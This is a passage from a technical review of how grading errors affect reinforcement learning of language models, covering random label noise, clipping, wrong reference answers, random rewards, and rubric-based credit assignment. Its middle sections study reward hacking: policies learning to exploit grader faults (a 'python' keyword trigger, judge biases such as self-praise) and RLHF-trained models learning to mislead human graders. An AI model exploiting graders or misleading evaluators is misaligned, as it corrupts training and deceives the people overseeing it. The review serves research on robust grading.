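$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The factor 1 − 2*p* equals J, and in this case it is exact even with GRPO's division. The comparison between rollouts is either correct or completely reversed, and it is correct more often when *p* is below one half.

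Plesner and colleagues compared this with three other ways of flipping 10% of the test results. J is 0.8 in all of them. The table gives the reward at the last checkpoint, measured with the real tests:

| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
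| All of one rollout's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Individual results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so their exact order means little. Still, for both models, the two kinds of flip that covered the whole group did less damage than the two that hit rollouts separately. Flipping rollouts separately can put a bad rollout above a good one while leaving the rest of the ranking intact, and it changes the mean and standard deviation for every rollout in the group.

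A similar problem prevents a comparison of false positives and false negatives in another of their experiments. They set the two rates separately but applied each kind of error to the whole group at once. When only one kind occurs, every rollout gets the same test score, so the group provides no information about correctness. When both occur, incorrect rollouts score higher than correct ones. Swapping the two rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged, so no number of runs could show which kind of error is worse.

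### When noise lowers the final level

Many training set-ups penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. The penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues add this penalty to their equation and show that "rate, not fate" no longer holds. The policy then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty, and a smaller J weakens only the pull of the reward.

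For example, suppose the starting model answers a prompt correctly half the time, and the penalty is set so that training with an error-free grader settles at 93% correct. With the same penalty and a grader that has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the equation gives 86%, and more training does not close the gap.

This may be why El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from random flips. Gupta and Joshi report that the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. A KL penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point, and training ended after a fixed number of passes through the data, so noisy runs could not catch up.

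Their training also lacked *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved outside a set range. Plesner and colleagues, for instance, used a range of 0.8 to 1.28 times the token's probability at sampling. In a short test by El Mansouri and colleagues, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of noisy, uncorrected training by about 6 points, which suggests that its absence matters.

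Plesner and colleagues offer a possible mathematical explanation. At 50% noise, the updates from correct and inverted grades cancel as long as the token's probability stays within the clipping range. Outside that range they don't cancel, and the remainder pulls the probability back. Clipping therefore limits how far a run of unlucky grades can move the policy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a grader checks ten features of each output. With a 15% chance of error on each feature, about 80% of rollouts contain at least one grading error. At that error rate, the true reward ended at 0.678 with clipping but fell to 0.083 without it. With clipping and a 5% error rate, it ended at 0.821, close to its level without errors.

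The model matters too, in ways that J does not capture. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on MBPP and saw no such contrast between noisy and clean training. Its best scores with noise ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, against 0.658 without, though each noisy setting had only one run. Their clean runs later fell to 0.505, so training was unstable even without added noise, and a collapse in a noisy run is hard to attribute to the noise alone.

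### Labels that are wrong every time

All these experiments flipped grades at random. A wrong reference answer causes a different kind of error, because an answer-matching rule will make the same mistake each time the prompt comes up.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started from mathematics problems that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had labelled for *Spurious Rewards* with the same model's answers that a checker had marked wrong. Many of these answers were actually right, but the problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 problems with labels they could treat as wrong.

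Compared with training on correct labels, training on these labels resulted in accuracy that was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

Calculating J separately for each question explains this. If the label is wrong, the rule rejects every right answer, so the false negative rate is 1 and J is minus the false positive rate. If 30% of the policy's wrong answers match the wrong label, J is −0.3 on that question, compared with 1 on a correctly labelled one. With half the labels wrong, the policy learns the right answers to half the questions and a particular wrong answer to each of the others. The average J is 0.35, which on its own would look like slow learning.

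The labels were easy to match because they came from the model's own errors, and the policy earned a 149% higher average reward on them than on correct labels. It did slightly better than the untrained model on the first attempt, but when each model had several attempts per problem and needed only one success, its score was up to 6.1 points lower. The training had made the policy more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve.

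Training on random numbers as labels did more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Hardly any answer matches such a label, so J is close to zero and Rad's equation predicts little systematic change. Accuracy may have fallen anyway because an answer that matches by chance is often the only accepted one in its group and so gets a very large advantage.

Human mistakes can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

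Zhu and Kang describe earlier claims of robustness to noise as invalid. This is fair for the experiment by Shao and colleagues, whose "100% wrong" labels were partly right. Zhu and Kang object to Lv and colleagues' result because random flips do not resemble the mistakes of a fixed rule, but this limits where the result applies and doesn't make it wrong. The results described as "good enough" and "destructive" also differ less than those words suggest. Plesner and colleagues' policy lost 1.4 points when they inverted 25% of groups, about what Zhu and Kang's lost with 10% wrong labels. The tasks differ, so this shows only that both papers found small losses at low noise.

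### Gains from random rewards

If J is zero, the grades contain no information about correctness, so training on them should not systematically improve accuracy. But Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In their review of the dispute that followed, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

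One explanation is contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before this training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random, format-only or wrong rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

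Another explanation is that clipping biases random updates so that they strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is working through mathematics in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. According to the rival view in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything, and stronger models can gain from random rewards whether or not they belong to the Qwen family.

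A later experiment makes it harder to attribute all such gains to memorised training problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a partly trained OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained no problems, only random tokens and an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction had a very different effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The reward could not have taught these models mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability they already had.

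This dispute changes how to read any claim that a model "learned despite noise". A policy trained with a bad grader may gain 20 points on an old benchmark because it now writes its answers in the expected format, or uses a method it already knew. Researchers can separate these gains from what the policy learned from the grades by comparing it with policies trained on random rewards and on rewards for format alone, but not by comparing it with the untrained model. Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box, and did up to 5.6 points worse on some tests.

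The result from Lv and colleagues holds up fairly well by this standard. Their run with 50% flips is a random-reward control, and the model did not learn in it, so the gain at 40% must have depended on the information left in the grades. Rad's run at J = 0 is a similar control, and it gained only 0.6 points. Using problems published after the model's release would be a further check against contamination.

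### Noise added on purpose

Some researchers deliberately add noise to accurate rewards. *ReDit* (2025) describes reward dithering, which adds a small random amount to each reward from a grader that gives only a few distinct scores. On average, the noise favours no rollout over another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GRPO earned much higher rewards early in training with dithering than without it.

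Grading errors flip verdicts, which reduces the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor J. Dithering, which adds noise with an average of zero, leaves that difference unchanged and only makes individual rewards vary more.

Dithering has the most effect on groups whose rollouts all get the same mark. Such a group normally produces no update, but dithering makes its rewards differ slightly, and GRPO divides these differences by their own small standard deviation. The resulting advantages are of ordinary size, however small the noise. They contain no information about which rollout is better, so any benefit has to come from trying more varied responses or from smoother optimisation, as *ReDit* suggests.

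The case for dithering is therefore strongest when the grader is accurate but coarse and many groups have tied scores. It doesn't justify using a less accurate grader, because that grader's errors weaken the signal as well as adding variation.

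## What happens when a model can learn to trigger a grader's mistakes?

When a policy can produce whatever triggers a false positive, training can make that error more frequent. An error that is rare at first can therefore end up mattering more than a common one.

Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and any answer that contains a certain phrase. The policy uses the phrase in 5% of its answers and is right 20% of the time with or without it. The false positive rate is then 5% and J is 0.95, so if the errors were random, they would barely disturb learning. But answers with the phrase get an average grade of 1 and the others get 0.2, so the updates make the phrase more common. If each update raised the odds of the phrase by 10%, it would appear in 48% of answers after 30 updates and in 86% after 50. The false positive rate would rise too, because it is the share of wrong answers that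 contain the phrase. If the grader instead accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, its false positive rate would stay at 20% throughout training.

### Four outcomes on one task

Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding errors to a grader. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, using problems from Reasoning Gym, a library that can generate unlimited problems. An exact rule gave the true reward, and the training grader was the same rule with a deliberate fault. They trained the models with DAPO for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

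They sort the results by what happens to the true reward:

- **Ideal**: the grader makes almost no errors, and the true reward rises as far as the task allows.
- **Delay**: it lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level.
- **Plateau**: it rises, then levels off well below the ideal run.
- **Collapse**: it eventually falls, in some cases to nearly zero.

They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems. These are the percentages solved on the first attempt:

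| Fault in the training grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
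| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

OLMo's 80.0% may reflect more than a delay, since the run ended before showing whether the model would catch up. The evidence for the larger differences is stronger, because plateaus and collapses recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

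Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the policy stopped using the penalised notation. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. But if a grader rejects everything in one subject, the policy can't escape this way and gets no useful signal there.

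With the 10% tolerance, the policy soon learned to give answers close to the right one. By about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rollouts got the same grade and learning stalled. Removing some of a grader's errors can make training even worse. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the tolerance, so that the grader accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This grader could make only mistakes that the original could also make, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the one-sided tolerance taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

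### Why one keyword did more damage than another

The "Certainly" and "python" graders had the same kind of fault, but the two words tend to appear in different kinds of answers. The policy trained with the first grader opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. The policy trained with the second wrote Python-like code, which was never run, and then made up a result. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

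With 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 90.0% of the problems at least once after "Certainly" training, close to the 91.0% after error-free training. It could still find the right answers, but less reliably. After "python" training, it solved only 4.0%, compared with 86.2% before any training.

To measure how well a habit goes with success, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*:

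$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs containing the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each output would get from an error-free grader. In the earlier group of eight, right answers had an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, and a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

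They tested the measure on three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained one model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about 30 with a negative one, each time with a grader that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
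|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with right answers spread and caused a plateau, even when they were rare at the start. Those associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common but faded if they were rare. The grader never penalised rare phrases, so these presumably faded because, before they could spread, the policy learned correct methods that didn't use them.

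In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't rank phrases by the damage they do. It is about +0.033 for "to the result" and −0.017 for "reason step by", yet "reason step by" did far more harm despite the smaller magnitude. The two factors are more useful separately. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates whether to expect a plateau or a collapse, and the frequency indicates whether a harmful trigger will survive long enough to spread. These are only tendencies, because phrases differ in other ways. For example, "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the collapsed policy repeated the prompt over and over.

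### Occasional use of an error-free grader

An error-free grader may be too expensive to use throughout training, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one only at regular intervals. In the plateau cases, using it every ten steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. In the collapse case, using it every ten steps only slowed the collapse, but using it every two steps prevented it.

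In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but also learned to do the work correctly. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the answers in each group tied and produced no update. The policy therefore learned only from the error-free steps, which restored its accuracy. Because the policy still used the trigger, a later check with the faulty grader would pass almost all of its answers.

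### Reward models and judges

The general problem is called *overoptimization*, which means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the true reward gets worse while the measured one keeps rising. Before these experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had derived formulas for it in training on reward models that score on a continuous scale. Later work on accept-or-reject graders has found that training can take several courses. Gupta and Joshi report plateaus, collapses and, in cases where the policy could alter its own grader, a rebound in which early attempts to cheat failed, the policy went back to honest work, and later attempts succeeded.

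Their survey also covers policies that exploited judges nobody had deliberately damaged. In one study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed under the same judge. Most of the five had settled within about 170 steps on worthless outputs that the judge accepted. In another study, 94% of a policy's outputs took on a single degenerate form. In a third, the training reward and the true reward diverged near step 450 with a generative judge, but the policy did not exploit a discriminative one. A later section covers policies that exploited graders of reasoning steps.

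Natural false positives do not always become more common during training. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs, but false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the policy found no habit that would reliably get wrong programs accepted.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to find a judge's bias. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four biases at a time. They counted a bias as found once the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

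They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any of the biases had taken hold. This is the odds of seeing the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one, so a value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Bias towards | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which the policy found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
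| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A certain format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| A certain tone | VerInstruct | – | never |
| A certain format | HealthBench | – | never |

The policy model generally found features sooner when they were correlated with success. This is consistent with the phrase experiment, because ordinary learning already makes such features more common. A larger bonus led to earlier discovery but did not change this relationship. The exact order of discovery means little because there were only six discoveries and one policy model.

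The self-praise bias took the model longest to discover and did the most harm on both HealthBench and VerInstruct. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. It scored 44.4 with the bias towards words and 43.2 with the bias towards tone. A trial run of 300 steps would have ended before the model discovered the self-praise bias on either dataset.

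These experiments concern the judge's errors. A policy can also raise its score by padding answers to meet easy criteria, which even a perfect judge would reward, as a later section explains.

### Human graders

People can also wrongly accept answers, and a policy may learn to make them do so more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF usually trains a policy on a reward model fitted to human judgements, and no one graded rollouts during their training either. For questions about long stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest unit tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had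 relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten.

| Training reward | Change in human approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
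| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The readers used their full time in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose, and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

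But the story experiments have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The policy received only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check its answers against the story.

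They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked for the reasoning before the answer, and then repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose. This weakens their claim that the missing text fully accounts for the original reward hacking, because the new model or prompts must also have helped prevent it.

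In a reply printed in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic. They argue that many developers cut long inputs and that people with little time cannot check a long source either. Their experiments show what can happen when the policy lacks the information to be right and the grader lacks the information to notice, but they provide much less evidence about human feedback in ordinary conditions.

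The programming result is better supported. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat either human study, so it is unknown whether the improved story model's remaining wrong answers would also have become more convincing.

### What decides whether a policy finds an error

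The first factor is how the model behaves before reinforcement learning. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word during training, so the fault that had ruined the other models had no effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which developers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true reward only levelled off.

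Exploiting a grader's mistakes also depends on the model's ability, because some triggers are hard to produce. Llama-3.1-8B was among the models that cheated little or not at all even after seeing the examples. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each of their four features, it produced the format feature 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly than the others once the policy had found it. A more capable policy may therefore exploit a grader fault that was harmless with a weaker one.

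The third factor is how much reward the policy can earn honestly. Egashira and colleagues varied how often the "python" fault worked. When it worked every time, training collapsed. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the run was close to ideal. Gupta and Joshi attribute the last result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from error-free grades, so it doesn't depend on how often the fault works. Average grades explain the result better. Code answers were hardly ever right, so with a 50% fault they earned about 0.5 on average. Once honest answers were right more than half the time, they earned more than code answers, and training favoured them. When the fault works every time, no honest method can earn more than the trigger does. This explanation also fits the rebounds in the survey, which occurred most readily where honest reward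 was scarce, and Wen and colleagues' story experiments, where it was almost unavailable.

Luck also plays a part, since only half of the ten runs under the same judge collapsed.

### Why J does not predict the outcome

When a grader's errors are random, the policy improves if J is positive. The "python" grader accepted every right answer, so J was one minus its false positive rate and could not be negative. Qwen's accuracy still fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for errors that a model can learn to trigger.

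This is hard to model partly because the error rate depends on the policy, which changes in response to the errors. A theory would also have to describe how learning carries over from one prompt to another, which the equation from Rad and colleagues leaves out. In the example at the start of this section, 20% of answers are right and another 4% are wrong but contain the phrase. If training only increased the share of accepted answers, without changing their proportions, right answers would end up as 20/24 of the total, or 83%. For a collapse to happen, the policy has to pick up a habit that it can apply to every problem, such as writing code and making up the result, faster than it learns to solve the problems.

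Conditional advantage captures some of it, but developers can calculate it only if they know the trigger and have a sample of error-free grades. They usually don't know a real judge's triggers. Faults can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" fault with the rejection of English answers, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely with the same two faults.

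## Does grading the parts of an output separately change what is learned?

Most of the graders discussed so far gave each answer a single verdict. If a developer instead grades the parts of an answer separately and just adds up the grades, the average update to the policy can be exactly the same as with one overall grade, even though grading in parts seems to give the policy more information.

### When splitting makes no difference

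Let $s(y)$ be the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make rollout *y* more probable. Before any division by the standard deviation, each rollout moves the parameters along $s(y)$ in proportion to its grade minus the group's mean. Over many groups, and apart from a constant factor, these moves average to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\,s(y)\big], \qquad g(y) = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid y]$$

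Here $g(y)$ is the average grade *y* would get if the grader marked it many times. Nothing else about the grader affects the expected update. Suppose an overall judge gives an answer 0.75 on average, and the weighted component grades for that answer also add up to 0.75 on average. If the two methods agree like this on every answer, their expected updates to the policy are the same.

The grades also add up within a single group. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, split the advantage of rollout *i* into one contribution per criterion:

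$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r} = \sum_j \frac{w_j\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j)}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if rollout *i* meets criterion *j*, and $\bar{c}_j$ is the share of the group that meets it. Suppose the earlier answer about sodium bicarbonate, which scored 0.75, is in a group of four whose mean is 0.578:

| Criterion | Weight | Met by this answer? | Share of group meeting it | Contribution to advantage |
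|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | yes | 0.75 | +0.078 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | yes | 0.50 | +0.156 |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | no | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | yes | 0.50 | +0.063 |

The contributions add up to 0.172, which equals 0.75 − 0.578. GRPO then divides each contribution by the same standard deviation, so the results add up to the advantage.

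Splitting therefore affects learning only if it changes something else, such as the size of the grading errors, how much they cancel out, which tokens get the credit, or how the grades are combined. Later sections cover the choice of weights and alternatives to adding.

### Are parts easier to grade?

A narrow question may be easier to answer than "how good is this?" *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement from the same workers. The workers read answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, factual errors and missing information. Separately, they chose the better overall answer from each of several pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, and the workers agreed with each other more often on the specific errors than on the overall comparison.

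The reward models trained on these judgements followed the same pattern. The model for missing information picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the model for overall preference picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. The models for irrelevance and factual errors classified 69.6% and 77.8% of text segments correctly, but this was a yes-or-no task, so those figures aren't comparable with the 57.2%.

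Grading parts separately doesn't guarantee a more accurate grader. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a large model score each item on a checklist written for the prompt. On RewardBench, which measures how often a grader prefers the better of two responses, the combined score was right on 88.5% of the reasoning pairs and 71.4% of the safety pairs. Skywork, a reward model that gives one overall score, was right on 98.1% and 93.0%.

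The checklist did help with some gross errors. Without it, the judge rated two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" and gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. A program that checked part of the list still gave both 100, so a narrow check can also miss an obvious fault.

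### When do the errors average out?

Even if each component grade is no more accurate than an overall grade, some of the errors may cancel when the grades are averaged. Take *K* components with equal weights, and let each grade have an error with variance *v*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\big[Kv + K(K-1)\,rv\big] = \frac{v}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)r\big]$$

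The bracket on the left adds up the *K* variances and the *K*(*K* − 1) covariances. With ten components and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 0.37*v*, so the ten grades reduce noise only as much as about 2.7 independent grades would (10/3.7). Twenty components would be equivalent to 3.0 independent grades, and no number of components could be equivalent to more than 3.3. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes for the same reason. Within a rubric, errors may be correlated because the judge misreads a passage that matters for several criteria, or because its general impression affects every verdict.

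The calculation so far covers only the noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the noise matters only in relation to the real differences between answers, and averaging can shrink those too. An answer with the right dose may lack the explanation, while another has the explanation but the wrong dose. Let the true component scores vary across answers with variance *u*, and let *q* be the correlation between any two of them. The same algebra then gives the ratio of signal to noise:

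$$\frac{u}{v}\times\frac{1+(K-1)q}{1+(K-1)r}$$

A single component has a ratio of *u*/*v*. For ten components, the second fraction shows how much more or less reliable the average is:

| Correlation between true scores, *q* | Correlation between errors, *r* | Signal-to-noise ratio compared with one component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | the same |
| 0 | 0 | the same |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 times |

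The full gain of 2.7 appears only if all ten components measure the same thing. If both the true scores and the errors are independent, the signal shrinks by the same factor as the noise, so averaging does not improve reliability. If only the errors are correlated, the average is less reliable than the individual grades.

This illustrative model assumes equal weights, equal correlations and errors unrelated to the true scores. It compares the average with one component grade, not with one overall grade. An overall grade measures the same average quality, so the real differences between answers are the same for both methods, and the comparison depends on the size of the overall grade's error. Splitting gives an error variance of 0.37*v*, which is clearly better if the overall grade's error variance is *v*, like that of a component grade, but gains nothing if it is already 0.37*v*. The algebra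 doesn't show which case holds, so the judge's error has to be measured.

### Sending credit to the right part

Summing the grades also hides which part earned which points. Suppose a group has two answers to the bicarbonate question. One applies the formula but gets the dose wrong, and the other gets the dose right without using the formula. If neither meets any other criterion, both score 5/16, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing, even though the judge found a strength and a weakness in each. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this reward ambiguity.

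When totals differ, credit can still go to the wrong parts of an output. For example, an answer might have ten sentences, each independently correct half the time, and a grader that makes no errors. If every token gets the credit for the whole answer, a wrong sentence becomes more probable whenever at least six of the other nine are right, which happens about 25% of the time. These mistakes cancel out over many groups, but they slow learning.

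*Local credit* avoids this by using each component's grade only for its own tokens. To see when it is safe, let $s_j$ be the direction that makes part *j* more probable, given the text before it. With the total grade, the expected update for this part is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\,s_j\Big] = \mathbb{E}[c_j s_j] + \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[c_k s_j]$$

If the grade of another part *k* does not depend on part *j*, the term $\mathbb{E}[c_k s_j]$ is zero. Dropping it leaves the expected update unchanged and removes the noise from part *k*, including any grading errors there. In the ten-sentence example, the total grade has a variance of 2.5, compared with 0.25 for the grade of one sentence.

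If each part's grade depends only on the text up to that point, the grades of earlier parts can always be dropped when crediting a part. The grades of later parts can't always be dropped, because an early sentence may affect what follows. For example, "The full requirement is 780 mEq" is true and would get full marks, but answers containing it might often go on to recommend giving the full 780 mEq at once, which is dangerous. If each part were credited only with its own grade, training would keep reinforcing the sentence despite the recommendation that often follows it. Reasoning steps can also affect later steps, so some methods credit each step with its own grade and all later ones.

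### Experiments with local credit

Wu and colleagues' detoxification experiment comes close to isolating the effect of where in an output the reward is given. They trained GPT-2 large with PPO to continue web text that tends to provoke toxic language. Their grader was Perspective, a service that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the policy got a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole output. In the other, it got a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score of the text before that sentence was added minus the score after.

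These sentence rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel. The totals in the two versions therefore differ only by a constant. But under PPO, a token's advantage depends on the rewards that come after it, so with sentence rewards, the toxicity of earlier sentences did not affect the credit given to later ones.

The untrained model's toxicity score was 0.192. Averaged over three runs, it fell to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity fell faster with sentence rewards, and the text remained more fluent. Perspective provided both the reward and the test score, so the result shows that the policy learned faster to get good scores from Perspective, whether or not those scores were accurate.

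The question-answering experiment from the same paper is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small language model, either on the overall preference model or on a weighted sum of the three specific ones. They gave relevance rewards after each clause, factuality rewards after each sentence and a completeness reward at the end. Human judges compared 200 pairs of answers:

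| Question | Specific rewards better | Tie | Overall reward better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more complete? | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Which answer is better overall? | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The difference in completeness is fairly convincing, and the judges also found fewer factual and relevance errors in answers from the model trained on specific rewards. In overall preference, that model had 61 wins and 49 losses. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The experiment changed the accuracy of the graders, the kind of feedback and the placement of credit all at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

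The specific rewards also conflicted with each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from about 102 to 179, and the completeness score nearly tripled because the policy copied long passages from its sources. When they removed the factuality reward, relevance rose but the answers contained many invented facts. In the variance model, relevance and completeness can be negatively correlated, in which case their sum varies less between answers than if they were uncorrelated.

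### Which tokens belong to a criterion?

Assigning credit locally requires knowing which tokens each grade applies to, which is easy for some outputs. *GenRubric* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, so the output is a list of criteria, and each criterion's reward goes to its own tokens. Tokens that only structure the list get the reward for the whole output. *DRACO* (2026) does something similar for agents, which take many actions, by giving every token in an action that action's advantage. If no criterion mentions an action, it is treated as having average quality.

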